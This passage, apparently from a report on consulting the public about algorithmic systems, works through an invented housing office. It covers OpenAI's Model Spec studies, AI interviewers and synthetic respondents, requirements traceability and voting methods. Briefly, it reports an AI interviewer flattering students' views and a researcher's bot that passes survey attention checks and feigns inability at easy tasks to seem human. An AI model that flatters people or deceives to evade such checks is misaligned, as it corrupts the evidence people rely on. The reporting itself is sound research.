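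The project's recommendations included testing for overreliance, monitoring the effects of AI after release and creating forums for public input. Most of these are tasks for a company or a regulator, and a model could not learn them from a list of principles, so a company that asks the public only how a chatbot should answer will miss much of what people in this survey cared about.

In 2025, OpenAI asked people about its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All of them could read English. They saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their ranking. (OpenAI had drawn on smaller pilots with a similar total number of people for an earlier version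 of the document.)

The people who ranked the answers did not read the Model Spec. A language model ranked the same answers according to the document, and its rankings agreed with theirs about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement rate is weaker evidence for the Model Spec than it looks. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences, and that a different model might interpret the document differently. The ranking model may have agreed with people partly because of that earlier training. OpenAI could have checked this by having the same model rank the answers without the Model Spec. If it still agreed with people 78% of the time, the document would have contributed very little.

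OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a language model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes by hand. This was slower, but the researcher inferred that people wanted the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. Staff then reviewed the proposals. OpenAI says that it adopted some, deferred some, and set others aside on principle or because they weren't feasible. The details below come from OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, and LLMBase gives a similar account:

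| Subject | Participants' view | OpenAI's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | The model should write it | Adopted: the text now allows it whatever the topic, politician or party | The old wording left room for doubt |
| Political content tailored to particular people | Many wanted more of it | Refused | Someone could use it to target individuals on a large scale |
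| Erotica for consenting adults | A large share supported it | Deferred | It needed more research and safeguards |

The adopted change clarified a policy that OpenAI already had. On the two subjects where participants wanted the model to do more, OpenAI refused and gave its reasons. The refusal was not necessarily wrong. Someone who sees one persuasive message written for one voter has little reason to think about a million such messages, and OpenAI notes that participants weren't asked to weigh these wider effects. But that gap could also have been a reason to explain the risk to participants, as a citizens' jury would have done, and consult them again before deciding.

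OpenAI also never showed participants the changes it had drafted from their answers, so they judged examples without seeing the rules. Anthropic's participants had the opposite problem of voting on rules without seeing examples. The housing office could avoid both problems by showing each draft rule on the same page as three applicants whom it would move up or down the list.

### Public input in 2026

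In January 2026, OpenAI researchers released more data from the same participants. Besides ranking answers, participants had rated six criteria for each prompt, such as whether an answer should give both sides, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write their own criteria. After removing unclear and irrelevant criteria, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) had about 15,000 for 986 prompts. Unlike on Polis, participants never saw each other's proposals. Only the person who wrote a criterion rated it, so the data can't show whether anyone else would have agreed.

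The collection has a full version and a short version, which usually keeps four highly rated and compatible criteria per prompt. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one person wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context and another wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. Only the full version includes these two criteria. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants. Training a model on the short version alone would leave out disagreements like this one.

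They tested the criteria on 140 prompts with 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part before. When the criteria gave one answer a higher score than another, individuals preferred that answer a little over 60% of the time. The scores predicted the crowd's average ranking better, matching it on about three-quarters of pairs.

In a larger collection, hosted under Facebook's name, people in five countries compared AI responses 233,319 times. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, which presents the collection, argues for deliberately generating responses that differ from each other, because this makes it much easier to learn how people's preferences vary. The same applies to a small survey, where a person who wants a blunt answer can't show it if all the options are cautious.

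None of this gave the public a vote on a company's rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that any employee can propose a change and that staff from several departments approve the final version. People outside the company can send feedback or take part in studies like the one in 2025. The housing office's director also keeps the final decision, but she could send each draft rule back to the applicants who inspired it and ask whether it matches what they meant.

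## Using language models to interview, summarise or stand in for people

It takes staff time to interview people and send the resulting draft rules back to applicants, and organisations now give some of this work to language models. A model can interview people, sort or summarise what they said, draft a statement for a group to accept, or answer a survey in someone's place, as a *synthetic respondent*. Each use needs its own evidence, because a synthetic respondent replaces the applicant's answers, whereas an AI interviewer only collects them.

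### Models that interview

The main attraction is scale. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic's chatbot Claude interviewed 80,508 of its users in 159 countries and 70 languages during one week of December 2025. When Anthropic (2025) first tried the tool on 1,250 professionals, an interview took 10–15 minutes. At 12 minutes each, the larger study would have taken human interviewers about 16,000 hours. Claude could also follow up on answers. Many users began by talking about productivity, but when Claude asked what that would make possible, some said they wanted more time with their families.

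In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 students to a text interview with a language model or a human about getting help with their studies. All the interviews followed the same guide and lasted about half an hour. The model took 3 seconds to write a question and the humans took 39, so the model asked more questions (31 on average, compared with 14) and collected 65% more text.

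Two coders then scored how specific a sample of the answers was, from 1 to 5, without being told who had asked the questions. Answers to the model averaged 3.6, and answers to the humans averaged 3.8. The sample of students was too small to rule out a human advantage of about 0.7 points. The human interviewers were also not experts, and they interviewed by typing, without tone of voice or facial expressions. Five of the 20 students interviewed by the model skipped questions, while none of the other 21 did. If people did the same in the housing office's interviews, they might skip the question about danger at home.

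A second study, *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), examined 428 turns by a voice model that interviewed 15 students about using AI. The model asked for an example or more detail in only 21 of those turns. It asked several questions at once in more than a quarter of the turns that contained a question, although the researchers had told it to ask one at a time. Students often answered only the first. The model also endorsed students' opinions. When one student predicted that companies would train employees with AI simulations, it replied that this could "definitely speed up learning processes". Such agreement may lead people to say what they think will please the interviewer instead of giving a considered answer.

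The set-up probably explains much of the difference. Guven and colleagues wrote the main questions themselves and built software that let the model ask a fixed number of follow-ups to each. Zhang and colleagues deliberately gave an ordinary model a short set of instructions. Both studies used models that are now old. Newer models may follow instructions better, but they can also be worse interviewers. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, tried replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 shortly before their study. With the same instructions, GPT-5 asked too many questions and let the conversation drift, so they went back to GPT-4o.

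Their study also shows who may drop out. They assigned 1,039 people in Germany to a spoken interview about migration, a typed one or a choice between the two, followed by an ordinary survey, but only 571 remained in the analysis. The researchers couldn't match about a quarter of the records because respondents had to type in an identification number. Others gave up, especially those who had to speak. Those who finished rated the interview at least as highly as the survey on most points, but many would prefer the survey next time. The housing office should be wary of high satisfaction scores, because the people who struggled most may have dropped out before giving one.

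Some people find a machine easier to talk to. Five of Zhang and colleagues' 15 students felt more comfortable because nobody was judging them, and one who spoke English as a second language liked that the model never seemed confused. But another student felt no need to go into depth. These students had little to lose, so their reactions are weak evidence of how a woman who hides her partner's violence would react. She may prefer typing to a machine, or she may suspect that it belongs to the same office as the ranking software. Running the model on the office's own computers, as Guven and colleagues did, would at least keep her words away from an outside company.

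*REConnect* (Damian, Ghimire and colleagues, 2025) argues that automated methods also miss a community's informal leaders, old grievances and quieter members. It draws on 26 software projects with communities in Nepal and Canada, including a tool to help homeless women find shelter. Because people ran this work, the projects are better evidence for the value of trust than for the failure of AI interviewers.

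A model can collect ordinary software requirements reasonably well. In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) used a model to run 33 interviews in which students played clients who wanted new software for a hair salon or ski resort. With a three-sentence prompt, the model fully elicited 61% of the requirements in the students' written scenarios and partly elicited another 13%. But when one "client" didn't know how customers should book and asked for help, the model described a booking process. Requirements from such an exchange may come from the model rather than the client.

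The scenarios also specified what the students should want, so the test doesn't show whether a model would uncover unstated requirements. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) reports that models often struggle with such requirements in free-form chat. As a compromise, a person can run the interview while a model suggests follow-up questions. In *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025), GPT-4o's suggestions were no worse than human-written questions, and were better when researchers guided the model with a list of common interviewing mistakes.

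### Models that sort and summarise

If all 6,000 waiting households gave an interview, reading the transcripts at five minutes each would take 500 hours. A model can sort them much faster, but someone still has to choose the sorting rules.

Anthropic had Claude assign each user one main hope for AI but any number of concerns. The largest group, 18.8%, wanted "professional excellence". A user who wanted to do better work and spend more time with her children could count towards only one of these hopes, so the ranking might change under a different rule.

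Readers can also forget whose answers a model has sorted. Anthropic first wrote that 67% of "people" viewed AI positively, then corrected this to "interviewees", all of whom were active Claude users. In separate public opinion research, it found that only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. The figures don't contradict each other because the questions were different, but a company that read only the interviews could badly misjudge its standing with the public. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) points out that better analysis does not make a group of respondents more representative.

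People can check how a model sorts transcripts. Wuttke and colleagues had a model divide their transcripts into 16,034 passages and label each by topic and type of argument. Trained researchers then checked the labels against written definitions and reported high agreement. But someone who has seen the model's label may be inclined to accept it, so housing officers should label their own sample before looking at the model's labels.

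Overall accuracy can hide the loss of a minority view. Suppose that 60 of the 6,000 invented households mention danger at home. A model that missed every one of them would still be right about this topic for 99% of households:

(6,000 − 60) / 6,000 = 0.99

A random sample of 300 transcripts would contain only about three of the 60, too few to show how often the model misses them. The office should also collect, say, 40 transcripts that officers know to mention danger at home, including some that only hint at it, and count how many the model finds. It should then check whether the summary still includes the concern.

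Participants can catch other mistakes. Consultation Guru describes Dembrane, a Dutch tool that transcribes small-group conversations and identifies themes while participants are still in the room to correct them. Some people won't contradict a summary in front of their neighbours, so they also need a private way to object. Learning for Sustainability's *AI can produce the record of participation without the participation* suggests asking a model for three interpretations instead of one, and letting participants revise the categories as well as comment on the summary.

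### Models that draft a group's statement

*AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiments on drafting, which used Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Members of small British groups each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted many possible group statements, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picked the winner. The members then criticised that statement, and the system revised it.

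Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, a modest lead over mediators who were other participants rather than trained facilitators. Group members also became less divided, although they exchanged written views through the system instead of talking to each other.

A statement can be popular because it is vague. All 20 of the housing office's jurors might endorse "The office should protect victims of violence", but the director couldn't use it to decide how to handle doctors' letters. A model used to find the most acceptable wording could easily produce a statement like this. The jury could have both a model and a facilitator draft the recommendation, then judge the drafts without knowing which is which. Jurors should say whether each draft makes clear what the director should do, and whether it includes their own main reason. If the three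 dissenters can't find theirs, they still need a minority report, however many jurors like the draft.

### A software ethics advocate

A model can also list ethical problems without consulting anyone. *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI based Systems* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025) describes a method that gives four copies of a model different roles. One drafts ethics requirements from a description of the system, one checks their quality, an "ethics advocate" criticises them, and one writes up the result. The researchers tested this on an app that translates Saudi Sign Language and another that detects fake reviews in Arabic.

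For each app, they interviewed one researcher who had worked on it, using a deck of ethics cards, for 30–40 minutes. They then calculated *recall*, the share of the requirements from that interview that the models also found, and compared it with the recall of a single model given one prompt:

| App | Requirements from the interview | Found by the four roles | Found by the single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
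| Sign language | 13 | 7 (54%) | 8 (62%) |
| Fake reviews | 8 | 7 (88%) | 6 (75%) |
| Both | 21 | 14 (67%) | 14 (67%) |

Across both apps, then, the extra roles didn't improve recall. The paper's conclusion gives higher figures, 81% for the four roles and 75% for the single prompt. These match what one gets by counting every machine-written requirement that corresponds to something in the interviews, so that an interview requirement matched three times counts three times:

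Four roles: 30 / (30 + 7) = 81%

Single prompt: 21 / (21 + 7) = 75%

The four roles did add more requirements that the researchers considered relevant and the single prompt lacked (16 across the two apps, compared with 5). These included an incident response plan and features for people with different cognitive and sensory abilities.

Recall only shows how closely the models reproduced the views of one developer per app. A deaf user might have named a problem that neither the developer nor the models had identified, and it would not have affected the score. Recall also counts all omissions equally. Both methods missed the requirement that everyone who helps collect data for the sign language app must sign a consent form, which matters more than many of the requirements they found. The researchers also scored only one run per app, and results may vary between runs. One response to the single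 prompt included a requirement for training videos of women in hijabs and niqabs, but this did not appear consistently when the researchers repeated the prompt.

For the housing office, such a list would be an easy way to prepare for interviews. A current model's list might well include the risk that some applicants hide a partner's violence. But the model would have no information that women in this city avoid the office because it shares its records, unless someone had written that down.

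### Models that answer in people's place

The most ambitious synthetic respondents imitate particular people. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues had a model interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then gave each transcript to a model that answered surveys as that person. The headline result was 85% accuracy on a long-running national survey, but this doesn't mean that 85% of the answers were right. The models matched about 69% of people's answers, while the people themselves gave the same answer about 81% of the time when asked again two weeks later:

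0.69 / 0.81 ≈ 0.85

Allowing for people's own inconsistency is reasonable, but the office would still get nearly a third of the individual answers wrong. It would also have to interview everyone for two hours first, so it could hardly use the method to avoid consulting them.

Later tests were less favourable. Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) compared people with their "digital twins", language models given each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Across 19 studies, the correlation between a person's answers and the twin's averaged only about 0.2 (1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship). The twins' answers also varied less than the people's.

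Models do worse still when given only a person's group. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. When the models answered as members of a group, their answers were often closer to what outsiders imagine members would say than to what members said. Their answers also varied less than the members' did, which is the flattening in the title. Newer models may imitate people better. But if a model gives the typical disabled applicant's answer every time, running it a thousand times will still leave out the applicant who disagrees.

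Synthetic answers also make it easy to document a consultation that never took place. An official could produce a thousand transcripts, a list of themes and some moving quotations in an afternoon. Learning for Sustainability makes a similar point about real meetings, where AI can write a polished report even if participants had no influence on how the issue was framed or interpreted. If the housing office uses synthetic answers at all, it should never count them as people consulted.

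Rehearsing interviews with a language model is a safer use, because nobody treats the answers as evidence of what people want. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) tests AI interviewers on simulated people. It also reports 15 studies with 450 real participants, using the same five interviewers and three topics, to check the simulation. The housing office could have a model play an applicant who gives one-word answers, then correct any problems in the interview guide before a real applicant sees it.

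### Machine-written answers in paid surveys

Researchers can also receive synthetic responses without knowing it. People paid to fill in surveys can have a model write their answers, or have a program complete the whole survey. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero (2025) found that about a third of the people they asked on a paid platform said they had used a model to help them answer open questions. This figure is not the share of answers that machines wrote, because some people who used a model may have denied it and others may have used one only once.

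To test the usual defences against bots, Sean Westwood built a program that answers surveys as an invented person (*The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, 2025). It passed 99.8% of attention checks, the trick questions meant to catch careless respondents and bots. It also pretended to be unable to do tasks that are easy for a machine but too hard for most people. The experiment shows that passing these checks is no longer good evidence that a person answered, but it doesn't show how many such programs are at work in commercial panels.

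Checks on who is answering, and where, are more reliable. Guven and colleagues held their interviews on site, partly to prevent students from using AI to write their answers. Giving each household its own code, as for a Polis vote, stops a program from answering many times. The housing office can check whether people wrote their own answers by repeating a few questions in person with a random subset. If the in-person answers differ from the online ones much more than people's ordinary inconsistency would explain, the online results are suspect.

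An applicant may have a legitimate reason to use a chatbot, such as needing to translate the questions or put her answer into formal language. Learning for Sustainability argues that an answer written with such help can be good evidence of someone's considered view, but weaker evidence of their first reaction or unaided understanding. The office could ask applicants whether they had help, and promise that saying yes won't count against them.

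### Testing a model against human answers

The office can test all four uses on a small scale before relying on them:

| Use | What to compare it with | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewing | Human interviews with other randomly chosen applicants, using the same guide | The model uncovers fewer serious concerns, or more people drop out |
| Sorting and summarising | Labels that officers assigned before seeing the model's | The model misses rare concerns |
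| Drafting | A facilitator's draft, with neither draft labelled | Dissenters can't find their reasons, or the draft is too vague to act on |
| Answering | Applicants' answers to the same questions, which the model has not seen | The model is wrong about the majority, or much less accurate for some groups |

The office can repeat the first three tests whenever it changes the model or the topic, and each needs only a modest number of people. A test of synthetic respondents shows much less. If the model correctly predicted what 200 applicants think about waiting time, illness and overcrowding, that would not show that it can predict their views on letters from a women's refuge. The office would have to ask the applicants to find out, and then it would not need the prediction.

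## Turning answers into requirements when people disagree

Whatever method the invented housing office uses to collect answers, it gets statements that programmers can't test software against. One applicant told an interviewer, "I could never find out why I was passed over." She may mean that no letter came, that the decision was wrong, or that someone was rude to her on the phone. Someone has to work out which she meant, then write down what the office and its software must do about it. Without a record of those steps, she can't check whether the resulting requirements reflect what she said.

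### From a quotation to a test

In the invented city, the record for her remark might look like this:

| Step | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation Q17 | "I could never find out why I was passed over." | Interview 17, twelfth minute |
| Theme T4 | Applicants get no reasons for decisions about them | Q17 and 22 similar passages |
| Value V2 | Accountability: the office answers for its decisions | T4, and what she said when asked why reasons matter |
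| Norm N5 | The office should give an applicant reasons that she can check and challenge | V2 |
| Requirement R9 | Within five working days of a request, the office must send an applicant her place in the ranking for a flat, the facts that affected it most, the source of each fact and a way to correct it | N5 |
| Acceptance test A9 | Twenty applicants read about an invented household and request its reasons. Every letter arrives on time but contains one wrong fact, and at least 18 people find it and know how to report it | R9 |

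A *norm* is a rule about what someone should or should not do. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European project on digital farming, uses autonomy to illustrate Van de Poel's scheme for turning values into norms and norms into requirements. A team that values autonomy might adopt a norm against steering users' decisions, then require the system always to show users their options. According to IoF2020, each step is a translation rather than a deduction, so two careful teams can start from the same value and write different requirements.

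The value in the table is based on her answer to a follow-up question, where she said she wanted reasons so that she could correct any mistakes in her file. If she had instead wanted to know whether to keep waiting or move to another city, the value would have been the ability to plan her life, and she would have needed an estimate of her waiting time.

Guizzardi and Guizzardi, in *Ontology-Based Requirements Engineering*, a summary of a 2024 talk, offer a useful check on such a requirement. It should reveal which options the system had, which one it chose and by what criteria. Their example is a driverless car that explains why it overtook another car. In the housing case, the options are other households, whose illnesses and debts are private, but the letter can tell the applicant how many households ranked above her and which rules put them there without identifying anyone.

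The test could also pass by chance. If only 75% of applicants could use such a letter, a test with 20 readers would still pass about 9% of the time. The office could test more people, or accept that risk and track how many real applicants report mistakes.

A small group can translate stakeholders' answers into requirements as long as it records how it did so. The Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy*, an account of a workshop on putting the city's digital values into practice, notes that inviting every interest group takes a lot of work, but that a record lets a smaller team account for its decisions. One participant suggested keeping the record online as a document that people could keep adding to.

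Hosseini, Azarbayjani and colleagues (2026), in *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints*, made a similar record for a proposed app that would estimate a home's wildfire risk from photographs. Before anyone had trained a model, they surveyed 30 residents of Los Angeles County, seven of whom also joined an online meeting. Privacy and data security were the most common concern (64.3%), but the main barrier to acting on the app's advice was cost (65.5%), which a better explanation would not remove. Their "AI Value Map" also describes, for each provisional requirement, what may happen if developers ignore it. The housing office should do the same, so that anyone who wants to drop R9 to save money has to read that, without it, applicants can't correct their files.

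### Whether two readers find the same theme

Researchers identify themes in transcripts by *coding* them, which means labelling each passage by topic. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a project in which a Pittsburgh food charity's stakeholders designed an algorithm. Two researchers labelled all the notes and transcripts by sentence or paragraph, and the rest of the team met weekly to discuss the themes. The team reported how many people raised each theme but warned readers not to treat the numbers as exact weights.

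Discussion can resolve disagreements without anyone recording how many there were. To measure them, the housing office could have two people label the same 100 passages separately. Suppose both mark 10 passages as "no reasons given", both leave 80 unmarked, and each marks 5 that the other doesn't. They agree on 90% of the passages, but they would often agree by chance, because the theme is rare. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

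Agreement expected by chance: 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745

Kappa: (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here, the readers agreed on only half of the 20 passages that at least one of them marked. They should reread the other ten together. Perhaps one reader included applicants who got reasons but didn't believe them. If so, the office needs a separate theme for those applicants, since a letter alone won't help them.

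Two readers can also agree and both be wrong. Housing officers may all interpret "passed over" as a complaint about waiting time, so at least one reader should be an applicant or someone else from outside the office.

### The IEEE 7000 value register

The IEEE 7000 standard, whose questions from ethical theories the office might use in its workshops, also provides a *value register* for recording the answers. VDAD, an online guide to designing software around values, quotes the standard's definition of the register as "an information store created for transparency and traceability reasons". The register holds the values people named, the decisions about priorities, and links from both to the requirements.

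Spiekermann and Winkler explain how to link values to system requirements. A *core value*, such as accountability, has several *value qualities*, which are the forms it takes in this setting. One quality of accountability is giving reasons that an applicant can check. For each quality, the team writes an *ethical value requirement*, a statement of what the organisation or the technology must do, with a testable threshold if possible. Engineers then list the threats to each requirement and write a control, or system requirement, for each threat. Every item has a number that links it to the one before.

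Some ethical value requirements apply to the organization rather than its software. A large help button in a shop's app won't help customers if the shop has too few staff to respond. The housing office's letter likewise needs an officer with time to correct the mistakes applicants report.

Looking for threats can reveal harm that the acceptance test would miss. If an applicant's place depends on a report of danger at home, her violent partner may learn from a clear and punctual letter that she reported him. A possible control is to let her choose where the office sends it. The team should add this to the register and record whether the idea came from an applicant, a refuge or an engineer. Otherwise, ideas that experts added later could look like applicants' requests.

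An office that keeps a register still has to make the hard decisions itself. ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022), which adopted the IEEE text as an international standard, states that it gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to apply values such as fairness and privacy. The office could follow every step and still not know how many points an illness should earn. There is also little independent evidence that the method improves systems. The technology chief of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, said the method would change 80–85% of how one designs a system and that he would use it again, but his interviewer was Spiekermann, who helped write the standard.

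### The Ethical Requirements Stack

Many software teams work in short cycles and keep revising their list of tasks, an approach called *agile* development. Agbese, Rousi and Abrahamsson (2026), in *The Ethical Requirements Stack*, fit ethical requirements into such a list by arranging them in four layers. They illustrate the layers with privacy in a fitness app:

| Layer | Fitness app | Invented housing office |
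|---|---|---|
| Theme: a broad principle | Comply with the GDPR, including on consent and deletion | Answer to applicants for decisions |
| Epic: a strategic objective | Users can withdraw consent to data collection at any time | Every applicant can learn and contest her place |
| Feature: something the system needs | Clear consent screens with permission controls | A letter of reasons |
| Story: a small task for developers | Users can view, change or delete their data at any time | An applicant can see the source of each fact about her |

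Even in this example, part of the meaning can be lost between the layers. If a developer built only the fitness app's story, users could delete their data but the app could go on collecting more, so the epic also needs a story about stopping collection. The housing office should therefore check upwards as well as downwards, asking whether the stories under an epic would together achieve it.

Agbese and colleagues tried the stack in two workshops of about three hours each, in which ten researchers played managers, developers and other stakeholders. The researchers wrote 249 requirements and ChatGPT produced 620. ChatGPT's were mostly detailed stories, while the researchers focused on broader themes and epics. Both did too little analysis of who the stakeholders were.

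Nobody who depended on a real app took part, and nobody built or deployed anything based on the requirements. The trial therefore shows that people can sort requirements into layers, but not that the result serves users better. It also doesn't show how many of the 869 requirements anyone wanted. In the housing office's list, each story should link to a quotation as well as a principle, and the team should label any story without a quotation as the team's own idea.

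### What happens to the word "fair"

An applicant who asks for a fair ranking may mean that everyone should follow the same rules, that the worst-off should come first, or that an officer should listen to her. An engineer is likely to look for something to count. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025) proposes turning values into measurable indicators and enforceable constraints, using fairness in a healthcare triage system as an example. This is useful because nobody can test a system for fairness without defining it. But choosing a measure also settles part of the disagreement over what fairness means, as it did when Amsterdam chose one for Smart Check.

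A measure can also hide the people who prompted it. Suppose the invented office requires its software to miss urgent cases equally often among women and men. Its records contain 200 women and 200 men in urgent need, and the software ranks 20 of each too low. The test gives 10% for both groups, so the software passes. But another 60 women are hiding a partner's violence, and the software ranks all of them too low as well:

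Women: (20 + 60) / (200 + 60) ≈ 31%

Men: 20 / 200 = 10%

The test counts these 60 women as correctly ranked because the records show no danger. Adjusting the software will not change this. The office would have to get information from another source, such as a refuge, or let officers depart from the ranking.

Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues, in *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems* (2026), recommend stating which interpretation of a value a team is measuring and asking affected people whether the system respects the value in practice. It also helps to keep the parts of a value that nobody can measure. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes hard goals, which a system must satisfy, from soft goals, which capture qualities such as autonomy or discomfort. The office could make the five-day deadline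 a hard goal and respect for applicants a soft goal, then ask people who received letters whether they felt respected.

### Why people disagree

Once the office publishes its draft requirements, people will object to them. Before counting votes, the office should find out whether the objectors have misunderstood the draft, stand to lose from it, or think it is wrong.

A tenant may oppose the letter of reasons because he thinks it will tell other applicants about his illness. Showing him a sample letter could end the dispute. Staff in the food charity's project had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives. The volunteers' answers varied a great deal, and when staff saw them, one staff member began to question how much weight she gave to travel time.

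A man who has waited nine years for housing and a couple living in one room with a baby may both understand a rule and still disagree about it, because each wants the rule that houses them sooner. The office can calculate what each would lose and look for a compromise. The man might accept extra points for children if they added two months to his wait, but not four years. The office could also phase in the new points so that people near the top of the list don't suddenly fall behind.

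Other people disagree even though they have nothing to gain. For example, of two neighbours who already own their flats, one thinks that taking turns is how strangers treat each other as equals, while the other thinks the worst-off should always come first. Neither a sample letter nor a concession will settle this. They can listen to each other's reasons, but someone may still have to choose between the two views.

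People often have both a personal stake in the answer and a principle behind their view. An interviewer can separate the two by asking the man who has waited nine years whether he would still want waiting time to count if he had applied last month. If he would, the office should treat his view as more than self-interest.

Software can help identify where stakeholders' values may clash. In *HM-Req* (2026), a method for systems that monitor people, stakeholders attach one of 56 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list to a requirement and explain their choice. The software then scores how far apart the values are in Schwartz's scheme. A high score is a reason for the engineer to discuss the requirement with the stakeholders, not to reject it. This is sensible because two people with very different values may still want the system to do the same thing.

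A better design can also remove some conflicts. *The 10 Principles of Value*, a book chapter, uses airport scanners to show that an apparent choice between privacy and security can be avoided. At least one European manufacturer developed a third kind of scanner, which let passengers keep their hands down, and airports seemed to be adopting it by 2021. The housing office could remove a similar conflict by asking a doctor for a yes or no instead of reading an applicant's medical file. However, a better design can't resolve a conflict between two families who need the same flat.

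### When a vote goes in circles

Suppose the invented council asks three groups of 100 applicants whether flats should go mainly by need, by waiting time or by lottery:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families in crowded flats | Need | Waiting time | Lottery |
| Long-term applicants | Waiting time | Lottery | Need |
| New applicants living alone | Lottery | Need | Waiting time |

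Every ranking makes sense. Long-term applicants put need last, for instance, because they have watched needier newcomers overtake them. But when the council compares the options two at a time, it gets this:

Need beats waiting time, 200 to 100

Waiting time beats the lottery, 200 to 100

The lottery beats need, 200 to 100

Whichever option the council picks, there is another that two-thirds of the applicants prefer. This is a *voting cycle*, and it can happen even though each person's ranking is consistent.

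A chairperson who knows the rankings can choose the winner by choosing the order of the votes. If the council first votes between need and waiting time, need wins and then loses to the lottery. If it starts with waiting time and the lottery, waiting time wins and then loses to need. If it starts with the lottery and need, the lottery wins and then loses to waiting time. Each result would look like a clear majority decision in the minutes.

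The council should publish all three comparisons and admit that the applicants have no collective favourite. It could then propose a mixture, such as sorting applicants into broad bands by need, ordering each band by waiting time and drawing lots to break ties. The groups may prefer this, but none has ranked it yet, so the council has to ask them.

### The Borda count and WeBuildAI

The *Borda count* uses everyone's full ranking at once. With three options, a voter gives her first choice 2 points, her second 1 and her last 0, and the option with the most points wins. Lee and colleagues give an example with two voters. One ranks the options a, b, c and the other ranks them b, c, a:

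a: 2 + 0 = 2

b: 1 + 2 = 3

c: 0 + 1 = 1

Option b wins because neither voter ranks it last. But in the housing council's cycle, all three options get 300 points, so the Borda count can't resolve a perfectly balanced disagreement.

Its results also depend on which options are on the list. Suppose 60 residents prefer need to waiting time and 40 prefer the reverse, so need wins. Someone then adds "waiting time, counted in months", and everyone ranks it just below ordinary waiting time:

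Need: 60 × 2 + 40 × 0 = 120

Waiting time: 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140

Waiting time now wins, although nobody has changed their mind. An office that uses this method should let people comment on the list of options before they rank them.

The food charity, 412 Food Rescue, faced less of this problem because the options were organisations that could receive a donation. Its staff matched surplus food from shops and canteens with organisations such as food pantries, and volunteers drove it there. A fifth of these organisations got 70% of the donations, partly because busy staff chose whoever came to mind. The charity wanted an algorithm that would spread donations more fairly without making volunteers drive too far.

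The researchers recruited three staff members, five individual volunteers, one group of volunteers, and representatives of eight recipient organisations and six donors. Participants compared 40–50 pairs of possible recipients, described by factors such as distance, local poverty and the time since the last donation. A model learned from the answers how much weight each participant gave each factor. Many participants also wrote their own scoring rules. Of those who completed the process, ten said the learned model represented them better and five chose their own rules.

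The two methods sometimes drew different views from the same person. One staff member stressed poverty and income in her scoring rule but travel time when she compared pairs. She chose the learned model, explaining that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. A representative of one recipient organisation preferred his own rule, although it predicted 76% of his answers and the learned model predicted 90%. He thought policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case reactions.

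For each donation, every participant's model ranked all the eligible organisations, and a weighted Borda count combined the rankings. A member of staff then saw the top twelve and made the final decision. The participants had chosen how much weight each group should get, and their choices averaged 46% for staff, 24% for recipient organisations, 19% for volunteers and 11% for donors. Each group's share was split equally among its members, so each of the three staff members' models had about 15 votes out of 100, and each of the eight recipient organisations' models had 3.

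The researchers tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations:

| Result | Staff's actual choices | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of donations to the half of organisations that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Inequality between organisations (0 = equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

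The algorithm did better on every row, but only in a simulation. Choosing recipients at random gave an even lower inequality score of 32, though without favouring poorer areas. The researchers didn't compare the algorithm with one that staff had designed alone, so the gains may come from using any consistent algorithm with these factors, whether or not stakeholders set the weights.

The system combined votes carefully, but the people with the most at stake, those who ate the food, had no models. Lee and colleagues explain that these people generally didn't know how the donations reached them, and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations represented their interests. The researchers planned to include the people themselves later.

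### Protecting a small group

Suppose the housing council has to decide how applicants receive their reasons. A letter to the home address suits 5,940 of the 6,000 waiting households. In the other 60, a violent partner might open it. The council could decide in several ways:

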